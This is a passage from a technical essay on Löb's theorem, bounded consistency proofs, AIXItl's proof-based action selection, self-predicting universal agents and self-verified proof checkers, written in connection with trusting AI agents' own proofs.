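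Much shorter proofs exist. In 1979, Harvey Friedman asked how long a proof PA needs to show that no PA proof of length at most *n* ends in a contradiction. He showed that the proof must have length at least *n*^ε, for some fixed ε greater than 0, and asked whether a polynomial in *n* is enough. Pavel Pudlák later showed that it is, for PA and for the standard axioms of set theory. Pudlák explains in *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) that a proof of length *n* contains no formula longer than *n*, so a definition of truth for formulas of limited complexity is enough to show that every line is true. The same argument, applied to a proof that ends in P, gives □ₙP → P without an exhaustive search.

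Friedman's lower bound comes from a finite version of Gödel's sentence, equivalent to "This sentence has no proof of length at most *n*". The sentence is true, so any proof of it must be longer than *n*. It also follows by a short argument from the claim that no short proof yields a contradiction, so the proof of that claim cannot be very short either. For one kind of proof system, Pudlák reports a lower bound of about *n*/(log *n*)² on the length of that proof. When such a system has finitely many axioms and can code sequences, the proof also has an upper bound proportional to *n*. In these systems, a proof that no proof of up to a million symbols yields a contradiction will be nearly as long, up to a constant factor, as the longest proofs it covers.

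A stronger system can do this with a far shorter proof. If it proves outright that PA is consistent, it can substitute a particular *n* into that theorem, and the length of the resulting proof grows only with the number of digits in *n*. A much weaker system probably needs longer proofs than PA does. Pudlák conjectures that for any system there is a stronger one whose consistency up to length *n* cannot be proved in the first system by proofs of length polynomial in *n*. Proving this would also prove that P ≠ NP, a major unsolved problem in computer science. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) explains that if such conjectures are true, a sceptic who accepts only a weak system would find that any proof she accepts rules out only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself.

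### Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem

Each of these proofs is for one fixed limit *n*. Designers would rather have a single proof that covers every *n*, so that they don't need a new one whenever the agent gets a faster computer. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves that Löb's theorem applies again in this case.

The theorem concerns a formula p(k) about a number k, which we can think of as the agent's budget. The proof system must be able to represent computable functions, write the number k in about log k symbols, and allow abbreviations in proofs. Let E(k) be a bound on how long a proof the system needs to verify that a proof of k characters exists. Finally, let f be a computable function that eventually outgrows every constant multiple of E(*c* log k), for every constant *c*. Then:

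> If the system proves that □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for every k, then there is a number k̂ such that the system proves p(k) for every k greater than k̂.

The condition on f is easy to meet. Critch argues that in practical systems E(k) should be roughly proportional to k. In that case, f only has to grow faster than the logarithm, and f(k) = k is more than enough.

Critch's proof follows Löb's, with a length limit on every box. It starts from a formula ψ(k) that is provably equivalent to □_g(k) ψ(k) → p(k), where g grows faster than log k and E(g(k)) grows more slowly than f(k). The length of two joined proofs is the sum of their lengths plus a little extra. For large k the total stays below f(k), so the assumption about p(k) still applies where Löb's argument needs it. For small k the total may be too long, so the conclusion begins only at k̂.

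Suppose p(k) is the statement that a pump agent with a budget of k symbols never overdoses anyone. The designers hope to prove in general that if p(k) has a proof within the budget, then p(k) is true. If they succeed, the system can already prove p(k) for every large enough budget without this assurance, so a general proof of trust is available only where it is unnecessary.

This is consistent with the polynomial proofs for fixed *n*, because a proof that covers every k is much more economical. When f(k) = k, the designers could apply it to a particular budget by adding about log k symbols. Friedman's bound already rules out such short certificates when p(k) is a falsehood, and Critch's theorem extends this to any p(k) that the system does not already prove for all large k. (Critch's own use for the theorem was to show that programs can cooperate on the strength of proofs about each other.)

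### Willard's systems that assume their own consistency

PA becomes inconsistent if a designer adds the axiom "this system, including this axiom, is consistent". Dan Willard spent decades looking for systems that remain consistent with such an axiom added. He found it hard to see how people could motivate themselves to think without tentatively presuming that their own thinking is consistent. *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (Willard, 2011) brings together consistent systems that contain an axiom of this kind.

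Willard's systems can prove their own consistency and remain consistent because they are too weak to carry out Löb's proof. Line 5 requires the system to show that whenever some number codes a proof of S, a much larger number codes a proof of □S. To show this, the system must be able to prove that sufficiently large numbers exist. Some of Willard's systems prove that any two numbers have a sum but not that any two have a product. Doubling 2 ten times gives 2,048, while squaring it ten times gives a number with 309 digits. Without multiplication, the system has no general way to prove that the numbers produced by repeated squaring exist.

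Even these systems cannot fully justify confidence in ordinary proofs. They rule out contradictions reached by semantic tableaux, a proof method with no rule for passing from A and A → B to B. Lines 3 and 4 of Löb's argument depend on that rule. In pure logic, the same sentences can be proved without it, but Pudlák notes that eliminating it can lengthen a proof by more than any fixed tower of exponentials. A system could therefore be free of contradictions that tableaux can reach in a feasible length and still leave the agent with doubts about its ordinary proofs.

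There is little room to strengthen Willard's systems. Combined results by Pudlák, Solovay, Nelson, and Wilkie and Paris show that natural systems cannot prove their own consistency for ordinary proofs if they prove that every number has a successor. Some of Willard's systems do prove their own consistency for ordinary proofs, but they cannot prove that every number has a successor. Building on work by Adamowicz and Zbierski, Willard also showed that natural systems which prove that any two numbers have a product cannot prove their own consistency even for tableau proofs. He acknowledges that these limits are severe. *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency* (2019) constructs such a theory in a different way, so a theory can prove its own consistency without relying on Willard's methods.

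These systems are exceptions to the claim that no system proves its own consistency, which is a careless version of Gödel's theorem. But they give an agent little reason to trust itself. Willard's systems take their own consistency as an axiom, and the evidence that adding this axiom is harmless comes from a proof in a stronger system. Even a consistent agent can also believe falsehoods, as does the agent that believes PA is inconsistent.

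### Artemov's argument that PA proves its consistency

Sergei Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, accepts Gödel's mathematics but disputes what it shows. He has argued since *The Provability of Consistency* (2019) that the usual formula for consistency, Con(PA), is stronger than consistency itself.

Con(PA) begins with "for every number x", but PA's axioms hold for both the ordinary numbers and larger structures with extra, "non-standard" elements that come after all the ordinary ones. Con(PA) is false in some of these structures because an extra element satisfies the formula for "codes a proof of 0 = 1", even though that element corresponds to no text that anyone could write down. In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2024) therefore returns to what he takes to be David Hilbert's conception of consistency as an infinite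 series of statements, one for each derivation D, that D contains no contradiction.

Artemov proves a whole series at once with what he calls a selector proof. It consists of a computable function s that takes any number x and produces a PA proof of "x does not code a proof of 0 = 1", and a single PA proof that s succeeds for every x. In *Provability of Consistency* (2026), he builds s with the same limited truth definitions that Pudlák uses. Given a derivation, s finds how complex its formulas are, picks a truth definition that covers them, and shows that every line is true, so 0 = 1, which is not true, cannot be one of the lines.

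Mathematicians do accept proofs of this form. Complete induction, for example, has one instance for each formula, and the textbook argument for it gives a method for constructing a PA proof of any instance. The survey *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) credits Artemov's work with vindicating Hilbert's programme to some extent.

Others were unconvinced by Artemov's argument. Replying to him on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, Chow (2019), in *Forward: Provability of Consistency*, compared it with an older one by Michael Detlefsen that he had also found unpersuasive. Heck (2019), in a post of the same title, asked what it could mean to understand Con(PA) in any way other than the standard one. On the standard interpretation, x ranges only over ordinary numbers, and the formula is true exactly when PA is consistent, even though other structures also satisfy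 PA's axioms.

A post titled *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* objects that the replacement is too weak, and compares it to J. Barkley Rosser's trick of counting a proof of a sentence only if no earlier proof establishes its negation. PA has a proof that 0 ≠ 1, so no later proof of 0 = 1 can count. PA can check the finitely many earlier proofs individually, and so it proves that it is consistent in Rosser's sense. This should not reassure anyone that PA is consistent in the ordinary sense. Artemov replied that the post's "Artemov consistency" was a technical notion he had rejected, and that his real proposal was different. Riki Heck answered that Artemov's proof was just an informal proof of the informal version of the same thing.

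Gadsby does not take sides on what consistency means, but he discusses a result, which he credits to the logician Ignjatović, that shows how little the formal part of Artemov's proof establishes. PA has a selector proof that a system W is consistent exactly when PA proves "if PA is consistent, then W is consistent". When W is PA, that conditional is trivial. The argument in one direction is short. For any x that does not code a contradiction in PA, PA can confirm this by calculation. If x does code one, then PA is inconsistent and proves everything, including that x codes no contradiction. Either way, PA has the proof that the selector is supposed to supply.

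Artemov knows about selectors like this and calls them gerrymandered. He requires a selector to come from a genuine mathematical argument for consistency, and uses the formalization in PA only to check that this argument relies on no axioms beyond PA's. He points out that Gödel's theorem needs a similar judgement, since someone has to decide that Con(PA) expresses consistency and Rosser's formula does not. This is a fair reply about the meaning of "consistency", but it means the reassurance comes from the mathematical argument. A program that only checks formal proofs would accept the gerrymandered selector as readily as Artemov's.

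The slides titled *serial discussion* raise a further objection that is central for a formal agent. Artemov's theorem is that PA *proves* each x to be harmless. Concluding that each x *is* harmless, for all x together, requires reflection over PA's proofs, which PA lacks. PA can make this step for any particular x, as it can for any proof it is given. Artemov does not claim to derive □P → P or Con(PA), and he says that selector proofs add no new theorems to PA.

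Artemov nonetheless concludes that formal systems face no intrinsic logical barrier to verifying their actual derivations. This is right if it means that an agent can certify each derivation as it comes up. But the agent could also read the last line of a derivation to see that it does not end in 0 = 1. The agent needed a guarantee beforehand that whatever it proved would be true, and Löb's theorem still rules that out under Artemov's method.

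### Which reasoners the theorem covers

Löb's theorem applies to any system that has proofs a program can check, enough arithmetic for the diagonal lemma, ordinary logical inference, and a provability predicate that satisfies the three derivability conditions. Any reasoner whose conclusions form such a system is subject to the theorem, whatever it is made of. Better hardware or a complete copy of its own source code would not exempt it.

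Löb's theorem also has a version for programming languages. Some languages guarantee that every program halts, and a program of a certain type in such a language can serve as a proof of the corresponding statement. A self-interpreter, written in the language itself, would take the text of a program and produce its result. It would play the part of □P → P by turning a description of a proof into the thing proved. nLab's *Löb's theorem* notes that a language of this kind cannot have a self-interpreter if Löb's theorem applies to it.

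Löb's theorem does not apply to a reasoner that fails one of its conditions. Willard's systems avoid the theorem by giving up arithmetic or inference rules that most agents would need. A program that guesses its conclusions, and would withdraw them when challenged, may not have a fixed set of theorems.

Löb's theorem limits what a mathematician can assert if she asserts only what she has derived from PA. She may also believe that PA is sound, perhaps because its axioms seem obviously true of the natural numbers, but then her beliefs go beyond what PA proves. A designer can give a program the same belief by adding it as an axiom. Löb's theorem does not settle whether everything a person would conclude on reflection forms a formal system to which the theorem applies.

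## What AIXItl proves, and whether it can prove it of itself

AIXItl checks proofs in a formal system, so Gödel's and Löb's theorems apply to that system. How much they matter depends on what AIXItl tries to prove. In Hutter's design, it searches only for proofs that other programs do not overstate how much reward they will earn, and it does so before it acts. The equation that defines AIXI determines what counts as overstating.

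### AIXI in one equation

AIXI and its environment take turns. In cycle k, AIXI outputs an action aₖ and receives a percept eₖ, which includes a reward rₖ. This continues until a last cycle m. In notation close to that of Wyeth and Hutter, AIXI takes the action

```
arg max_aₖ Σ_eₖ  max_aₖ₊₁ Σ_eₖ₊₁  …  max_aₘ Σ_eₘ  (rₖ + … + rₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ)

where ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) is the sum of 2^(−ℓ(q)) over all programs q
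that answer the actions a₁…aₘ with the percepts e₁…eₘ
```

The quantity ξ represents AIXI's predictions about its environment. Each program q is a hypothesis about that environment, and ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves the program's weight. A program whose output doesn't match the percepts so far contributes nothing. In the first line, each Σ sums over the possible next percepts, and each max selects the best action in response.

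Suppose AIXI is in its last cycle and only two environment programs fit everything it has seen, one of 10 bits and one of 13. The shorter program has eight times the weight. Under the shorter program, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives 0. Under the longer one, the left button gives 0 and the right button gives 10. If we count the longer program's weight as 1, left scores 8 × 1 = 8 and right scores 1 × 10 = 10, so AIXI presses the right button.

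The equation sums over the ways the environment might behave, but it assumes that AIXI will choose every later action by the same rule. It has no term for the possibility that something in the environment changes how AIXI chooses.

No computer can evaluate ξ exactly, because some of the programs q run forever without producing the next percept and no general method identifies them. Hutter (2003) points out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that an algorithm can still produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's action, although nobody can be sure when it has settled.

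### How AIXItl uses proofs

Hutter's computable version, which dates from *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), chooses among candidate programs. In each cycle, a candidate p reads the history h and outputs an action and a number wₖ. The number is p's claim about how much reward it will earn from now on. The true figure, V(p, h), is what p would earn on average if it stayed in control until the end, where the average covers every environment program that fits the history, with AIXI's weights. Hutter calls p a "valid approximation", written VA(p), if its claims are never too high:

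> VA(p): for every cycle k and every history h, wₖ(h) ≤ V(p, h).

A candidate may claim too little. If rewards are never negative, a claim of 0 is always valid.

V is not computable, but a program can approach it from below. A candidate can run some environment programs for a limited time, add up the weighted rewards it has found, and claim only that amount. With more time, these claims can come as close as we like to the value that AIXI would achieve.

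AIXItl begins with a setup phase:

1. Write out every string of l_P bits and check whether it encodes a proof of VA(p) for some program p. Keep each p that has such a proof.
2. Discard the programs that are longer than *l* bits.
3. Put a timer on the rest. If a program has produced no output after *t* steps in some cycle, stop it and record a claim of 0 and an arbitrary action.

It then repeats these steps in every cycle:

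4. Run all the remaining programs on the history.
5. Find the program with the highest claim and take the action it suggests.
6. Receive the next percept and return to step 4.

Hutter gives bounds on what this costs, up to constant factors. The last column applies them to very small limits.

| | Bound | With *l* = 20 bits, *t* = 1,000 steps, l_P = 100 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Setup time | l_P² · 2^l_P | about 10^34 steps |
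| Time per cycle | *t* · 2^*l* | about 10^9 steps |
| Length of AIXItl's own text | log(*l* · *t* · l_P) | about 21 bits for the three limits, plus a fixed part |

A machine that performs 10^18 steps per second would need about 400 million years for the setup and then a billionth of a second for each action. That setup would cover only proofs of up to 100 bits, or about a dozen characters, which is too short for a useful proof. Hutter expects l_P to be much larger than *l* in any serious case.

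His main theorem about AIXItl is that, on every history, AIXItl's claim is at least as high as that of any program that is within the limits *l* and *t* and has a proof of VA(p) within the limit l_P.

### Theorems about other programs

Every theorem that AIXItl uses has the form VA(p), where p is a candidate. After the setup, AIXItl does not search for proofs, though some of the candidates it runs may.

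VA(p) is a small soundness claim, since it compares p's output with the facts about reward. Löb's theorem does not prevent a proof of VA(p), because the theorem concerns everything the formal system proves, while VA(p) covers only one kind of output from one program.

However, the problem returns for some candidates. Hutter describes a program p that writes out a proof of its current claim in each cycle and claims 0 if it finds none. He considers VA(p) easy to prove for such a program, because one only has to recognize that p checks itself. But this requires inferring "the claim is valid" from "p has found a proof that its claim is valid". If p could write proofs of any length, this would be the kind of reflection that a consistent system cannot prove about itself. In a lifetime of m cycles, though, p can write at most about m·*t* symbols, and PA proves reflection for proofs of limited length.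 So Hutter's remark holds for a fixed lifetime, as long as l_P is large enough to allow that extra argument.

AIXItl also never checks whether the axioms of its formal system are true. Suppose a designer builds it on PA plus the false axiom "PA proves a contradiction". Its environment is a program that searches for this contradiction and, once it finds one, gives the highest possible reward in every cycle. The program will never give any reward, but the system proves that it will. A candidate that only waits could then include this reward in its claim, and the claim would pass the filter.

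The filter can also reject a candidate whose claims are all valid. Suppose a modest, reliable candidate also checks one PA proof per cycle and would claim far too high a value if it ever found a contradiction. If PA is consistent, it never finds one, and VA(p) is true. But if the lifetime has no limit, PA cannot prove VA(p), because the proof would establish PA's consistency.

Most good programs would fail the filter for more ordinary reasons. A neural network that plays excellent chess comes with no proof of how often it will win, so to pass it would have to claim almost nothing, and AIXItl would follow a weaker player with a higher proven claim. Hutter acknowledges that AIXItl is superior only to programs that justify their actions with high claims. He doubts that a program beyond a certain complexity could find good actions without justification, but he admits that its justification might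 not translate into a provable figure for expected reward.

### Whether AIXItl fits its own limits

Bensinger argued that AIXItl cannot consider itself because it is longer than *l*, and his dialogue put its size at roughly *t*·2^*l*. Hutter's bounds show that *t*·2^*l* is its running time and that its program text is short. If *l* is a million bits, *t* a billion steps and l_P ten million bits, writing down all three limits takes about 73 bits. The rest of the text is a proof checker, an interpreter and a short loop. Programmers have written proof checkers in a few hundred lines, so the whole text should fit easily into a million bits, and length is an obstacle only when *l* is tiny.

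AIXItl runs too long to be one of its own candidates. Its running time is at most *t*·2^*l*, and not far below that. A program that wastes its *t* steps and then claims 0 is trivially valid, and adding unused code after it doesn't change that. The filter therefore lets through a large share of all programs of up to *l* bits, and AIXItl has to run every one of them. If AIXItl's own text were among them, the timer would stop it and record a claim of 0. A second AIXItl with far larger limits could evaluate the smaller one without the timer stopping it first.

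Some participants in the 2014 discussion also took *l* and *t* to limit which worlds AIXItl considers possible, as though it ruled out any universe whose program is longer than *l*. Hutter did examine an agent of that kind, whose expectations come only from environment models of at most *l* bits and *t* steps, but he set it aside because it plans by brute force. In chess, it would be sure to beat only players that search through every line of play, and such players are very poor when given a realistic amount of time.

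AIXItl limits the length and running time of its candidates, but V averages over environment programs of every length and speed. One of those environments could contain a computer that runs AIXItl. A candidate has only *l* bits and *t* steps to produce a claim, but Hutter notes that a proof can establish how much reward a slow environment gives without running it.

### Whether AIXItl's own claims are valid

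If we ignore the time limit and treat AIXItl as a candidate, its claim in each cycle is the highest claim among the programs it has kept. Hutter's article does not address whether that claim is always valid, or whether the formal system could prove that it is. The sketch below is original and is not a published theorem.

The system must first be able to prove that the filter is sound, meaning that if a string of l_P bits proves VA(p), then VA(p) is true. PA can prove this because the proofs have a fixed length.

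The timer causes more trouble, because step 1 establishes VA(p) for the original program and step 3 then changes that program. Suppose p claims 10 in the first cycle because it will spend a long time in the second cycle working out a very good move. The claim is valid for p, but the timer will cut p off in the second cycle and substitute an arbitrary move, so the version with the timer may earn nothing. A designer can fix this by adding the timer first and requiring a proof about the program that AIXItl will run.

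Switching between programs is harder to deal with. A claim is valid if p would earn that much by staying in control until the end, but AIXItl may follow p for only one cycle. Imagine a robot with two cycles left. One candidate goes through a door in the first cycle and presses a button in the second, which pays 10. Another candidate always stands still, which pays 1 per cycle anywhere. These are their claims:

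| | First cycle | Second cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Door program | 10 | 0 |
| Waiting program | 1 | 1 |

None of these claims is too high, though the door program's second claim is far too low. AIXItl goes through the door because 10 is more than 1, then stands still because 1 is more than 0. It earns 1, although its claim in the first cycle was 10.

Hutter's theorem holds in this example, since AIXItl's claims of 10 and 1 are at least as high as the door program's claims of 10 and 0. But the door program would have earned 10 by itself, so making the highest claims does not guarantee the highest reward.

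A third candidate could rescue AIXItl by claiming 10 for pressing the button once the robot is through the door, and a large collection of programs will often contain such a candidate. But a program that already uses all its bits or all its time may have none left to justify a second claim. Since AIXItl follows the highest claim, it will tend to favour programs that use all their bits or time. Hutter raises the related worry that each program must be able to continue what another has started. He compares this to taking over someone else's chess game halfway through, and notes that changing players between games is much easier.

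A stricter filter would remove the problem. For a lifetime with a fixed last cycle, it could require that each claim satisfies

> wₖ ≤ the average, over the possible percepts, of (rₖ + wₖ₊₁).

A program's claim must be no more than the expected reward in this cycle plus its expected claim in the next. In the last cycle there is no next claim, so the limit is the expected reward alone. The door program fails this test because its claim is 10, while its expected reward and expected next claim are both 0.

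If every candidate passes, we can prove that AIXItl's claims are valid by working backwards from the last cycle. In that cycle, AIXItl takes the winning program's action and earns what that program would earn, so its claim is valid. Suppose AIXItl's claims in cycle k+1 are valid. In cycle k, the winner's claim is at most the expected reward in that cycle plus the winner's expected claim in the next. AIXItl's next claim is at least as high as the winner's, and AIXItl will earn at least that much. So its claim in cycle k is valid too.

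In 2014, a commenter remarked in passing that AIXItl outperforms only algorithms that a formal system can prove to perform well, and that AIXItl is not itself such an algorithm. The door example supports this for Hutter's design. Wherever AIXItl's own claims are too high, no sound system can prove them valid. A better filter would fix this problem, which has nothing to do with Gödel's or Löb's theorem. The problem also concerns only the claims, since a program that copies all of AIXItl's actions but always claims 0 is provably valid and just as capable.

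### Does AIXItl prove more about itself than a person can?

As Hutter specified it, AIXItl proves nothing about itself as such. Its own text could turn up among the programs in step 1, but nothing in the algorithm marks that text as its own, and the timer would reduce its claim to 0. It also uses only theorems of the form VA(p). AIXItl has no equivalent of what a person knows about herself but cannot prove, such as that she will be irritable after a bad night's sleep.

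A theorem prover given AIXItl's source code can prove that AIXItl produces an action in every cycle within a known number of steps, that no candidate runs for longer than *t* steps in a cycle, and that the action always comes from a program with the highest claim. With the stricter filter, it can also prove that AIXItl's claims are never too high. If a designer adds this prover to AIXItl and uses the quine method to give the whole program its own source code, the program can prove such theorems about itself.

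People can also prove these theorems about AIXItl, and Hutter proved some of them on paper, but people cannot prove anything comparable about a human being. So AIXItl can prove more about itself than we can prove about ourselves if its prover has AIXItl's source code. The advantage comes from having readable code, as it did for the pump, and AIXItl's use of proofs to choose actions does not add to it.

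Hutter compares AIXItl to a person who considers several possible reactions, estimates the consequences of each within a limited time and chooses the best. AIXItl does this with rigorous proofs and a blind search through every candidate, which he considers slower than human thinking but no worse in its results. The door example gives a reason to think the results may sometimes be worse.

### Two games that AIXItl loses

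Hutter models the agent and its environment as two machines that exchange actions and percepts. Each has its own work tape, which the other cannot read or alter. Wyeth and Hutter mention a common comparison with someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is running his mind. But when AIXItl runs inside a robot, other things can read its memory and detect its heat.

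In 2014 Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), devised two games to show the difference. In the Precommitment game, a robot called Rob carries cargo worth $1, and another agent, Omega, carries cargo worth $100. Rob's score is the value of the cargo that robots are holding in his home square after five steps. Omega will trade its cargo for Rob's, but only if Rob has committed to the trade beforehand. Omega cannot simulate Rob, so it checks whether the first eight registers of his memory contain a simple program that will drop his cargo on the next turn and do nothing else.

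A short program written for this game can overwrite Rob's registers, make the trade and carry the $100 home. AIXItl controls only the register that holds Rob's next movement, and the same large program occupies the rest of his memory at every step, so AIXItl cannot do this however large it is or however long it has trained.

The HeatingUp game gives Rob and Omega 2 points each if both cooperate. Rob can get 3 and leave Omega with nothing by exploiting Omega's cooperation, but working out how takes heavy computation, which heats him up. Omega can sense Rob's temperature and defects if he heats up, in which case both get 1. Rob should therefore cooperate and avoid heavy computation. AIXItl runs an enormous number of programs before every action, so it is always hot and always gets 1.

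Several commenters defended AIXItl. One blamed the wiring between AIXItl and the robot, since a designer could connect AIXItl's output to all of Rob's registers. Soares replied that AIXItl might then overwrite itself in the first step. The resulting program would no longer be AIXItl, so the theorems about AIXItl would not apply to it. Another commenter added that almost any agent able to overwrite itself would wreck itself before it learned enough to use that ability, and that the short winning program succeeds because its author already knew the rules.

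A more ingenious proposal keeps AIXItl intact. AIXItl outputs a complete program for the robot, in a language in which every program halts. The robot saves a backup of AIXItl, runs the new program to the end and then reloads the backup. A machine running AIXItl can thus rewrite its own code and, in principle, win the Precommitment game. The commenter who proposed this conceded that AIXItl would still not understand that it could die, and would have no control over the backup.

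A commenter suggested that in HeatingUp, Rob could run hot all the time and cooperate anyway, so that Omega could learn nothing from his temperature. This might work against an opponent that adapts, but Soares pointed out that it fails against the game's Omega, which always defects when Rob is hot.

Neither game requires Rob to prove anything difficult, so Gödel's and Löb's theorems do not explain the losses. AIXItl loses because its memory and heat affect the result, but neither is among the actions it can choose.

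One of the AIXI specialists who replied to Bensinger argued that AIXI's hypotheses already cover many physical changes to its body. Suppose that from cycle 718 on, a fault makes the robot's right arm move whenever AIXI chooses to move the left. This is just another computable environment, which AIXI can learn about. I find this argument convincing for damage between the decision and the arm, but less convincing for damage to the part that makes the decision. AIXI does have hypotheses in which the environment stops responding to its actions after some cycle and responds to a different program instead. But, as a commenter objected, these hypotheses are complicated, and AIXI has no evidence for them until the change has happened.

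In his 2003 article, Hutter accepts part of the criticism. A robot that works perfectly until its battery runs out has no time to learn that it should have recharged. He concludes that designers must build some survival skills into an autonomous robot from the start.

### Agents that predict themselves

The most direct way to make AIXI part of the world it models is to have it predict its actions in the same way as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter study such an agent, which they call joint AIXI, in an environment where each percept repeats the action before it. They prove that for some sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the correct percepts falls towards zero, while the probability that AIXI's own ξ assigns to them never falls below a fixed positive number. Joint AIXI's hypotheses gain or lose weight according to how well they predict its actions, so a hypothesis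 that is right about the environment can lose weight to one that is wrong.

Joint AIXI learns every deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes, if designers rescale its predictions so they always add up to 1. Even without rescaling, the failure may never occur in practice, because the proof assumes that an adversary picks the actions, and joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence itself.

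Researchers at MIRI had already tried a different approach. To include AIXI in its own list of hypotheses, they let the environment programs consult a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will output, including programs that toss coins and consult the same oracle. For example, a program might ask whether another program outputs 1 with a probability above one half. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is higher and no if it is lower. If it is exactly one half, the oracle may answer at random.

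This last rule avoids the contradiction in Turing's proof. Suppose a program queries the oracle about itself, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Always answering yes or always answering no would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and the rule permits a random answer in that case.

An AIXI that uses a reflective oracle can compute its actions with the same oracle its hypotheses use, so it can be part of the worlds it considers. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, partly because an algorithm can approximate such an oracle more closely the longer it runs. In their view, its serious limitation is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat a chance to improve its own program.

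*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) introduces Self-AIXI, an agent that learns about its own behaviour by watching it. AIXI plans by searching through all its possible future actions, whereas Self-AIXI predicts its future actions from its past ones, using a weighted mixture of policies written ζ. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward, assuming that it will afterwards behave as ζ predicts. Each choice is at least slightly better than the prediction, and ζ learns from the improvement.

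Catt and colleagues prove that, on average, the gap between Self-AIXI's expected reward and AIXI's shrinks to zero. One of the proof's two assumptions is that Self-AIXI's own policy is among the policies in the mixture ζ. This is not easy to arrange, because adding a policy to ζ changes how Self-AIXI behaves. Wyeth and Hutter report that reflective oracles provide a suitable set of policies.

The other assumption is that Self-AIXI would not, on average, fall much further short of the best possible play after the worst action than after the one it actually takes. How much greater the shortfall may be depends on how heavily the agent discounts future reward. If each step counts for 99% as much as the one before, it may be at most about 1% greater. Catt and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that Self-AIXI meets this condition except in exotic cases. They also tested practical approximations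 of both agents in five environments, where Self-AIXI beat AIXI in three and drew in two.

Self-AIXI still treats its beliefs about itself and its beliefs about the world as independent. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, drop this separation. Their agents have hypotheses about whole universes that include the agent itself. Such an agent can then use what it learns about itself to predict others. If it meets an exact copy of itself, its own decision to cooperate is evidence that the copy will cooperate too, even if it hasn't read the copy's source code. Universes that contain similar agents also have shorter descriptions, so an agent that prefers simple hypotheses expects to find others like itself.

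Meulemans and colleagues show that these agents' predictions become accurate if the true universe is among their hypotheses. They use reflective oracles to construct agents that meet this condition and whose hypotheses include every computable universe. Such an agent learns what it will do much as a person does, from what it has done before. It does not need a reflection principle, because it never has to prove that its predictions are right. But its predictions become accurate only with experience, so it cannot rule out a disastrous action in advance, whereas a proof about ten lines of code did so for the pump.

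## Proof checkers that have been proved correct by their own kind

The pump agent starts the pump only after a proof checker has accepted its safety proof, but the checker could have a bug and accept a false theorem. Real proof checkers have had such bugs. *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (Harrison, 2006) mentions an open problem that a theorem prover seemed to have solved until someone traced the solution to a bug in the prover.

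Many provers reduce this danger by allowing only a small part of the program, the kernel, to create theorems. The rest of the program can search for proofs by any method, because the kernel checks every step. But the kernel itself could have bugs. A full correctness proof has to show that the kernel's code accepts only proofs that follow the rules of its logic (a behavioural claim) and that those rules lead only to truths (a soundness claim). Since 2006, several groups have used provers to prove one or both of these claims about a prover of the same kind.

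### Harrison's two consistency proofs

HOL Light is a prover for higher-order logic (HOL), which is much stronger than PA and can make general statements about functions and sets as well as numbers. Its kernel is about 400 lines of code in the language OCaml. Harrison wrote a detailed model of most of this kernel inside HOL and used HOL Light to prove theorems about the model. By Gödel's second theorem, HOL cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, so he proved two results close to it:

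- HOL proves that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent.
- HOL with one extra axiom about sets proves that full HOL is consistent.

Both proofs assign a set to every type in the logic and show that each rule derives only true statements from true statements. HOL builds its types from two basic ones, truth values and "individuals", and the axiom of infinity states that there are infinitely many individuals. Without that axiom, one individual is enough. There are two truth values, so there are four functions from truth values to truth values, sixteen functions from those four to truth values, and so on. Every type is therefore finite, and any infinite set is large enough to represent them all. Full HOL can prove that an infinite set exists, so it can carry out this construction.

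With the axiom of infinity, the individuals must form an infinite set, such as the natural numbers. Other types then require the set of all subsets of that set, the set of all subsets of the result, and so on without end. HOL cannot prove that any set is large enough to hold this whole series, so Harrison adds an axiom stating that one is. The usual axioms of set theory already imply this, so few mathematicians would object to it. The two proofs are identical apart from a last step about infinity.

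The first result is useful even though nobody uses HOL without the axiom of infinity, because almost all the implementation bugs in HOL provers had involved renaming variables, and they led to contradictions with or without that axiom. For example, a function might take a truth value called *x*, ignore it, and return a different variable that is also called *x* but has an unspecified type. If the kernel replaces the unspecified type with "truth value" without renaming either variable, the two variables become one, and the function now returns its input. Renaming had been Harrison's main practical worry, and he proved that his model of the kernel's renaming code avoids such mistakes.

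The model omits the real kernel's rules for defining new constants and types, and it does not represent whether OCaml functions terminate. Harrison also knew that OCaml allowed a program to alter a string after creating it, which weakened the protection around the kernel's data.

A bug in HOL Light could also have produced a false proof that HOL Light is correct. Harrison thought it unlikely that a bug nobody had noticed elsewhere would happen to show up in this proof. He also noted that HOL Light can export its proofs to Isabelle/HOL, a prover with a similar logic but very different internals. I find the second answer more convincing because anyone can recheck the proof in Isabelle/HOL.

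### A checker that replaces itself

Milawa, a prover by Jared Davis, can replace its own proof checker while it runs. Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, describe how this works. The kernel, 1,700 lines of the language Lisp, begins with a checker that accepts only the most basic steps of the logic. A user can propose a new checker, but must first give the current one a proof of a "fidelity claim":

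> Whenever the new checker accepts a proof, there is a proof of the same conclusion that the original checker would accept.

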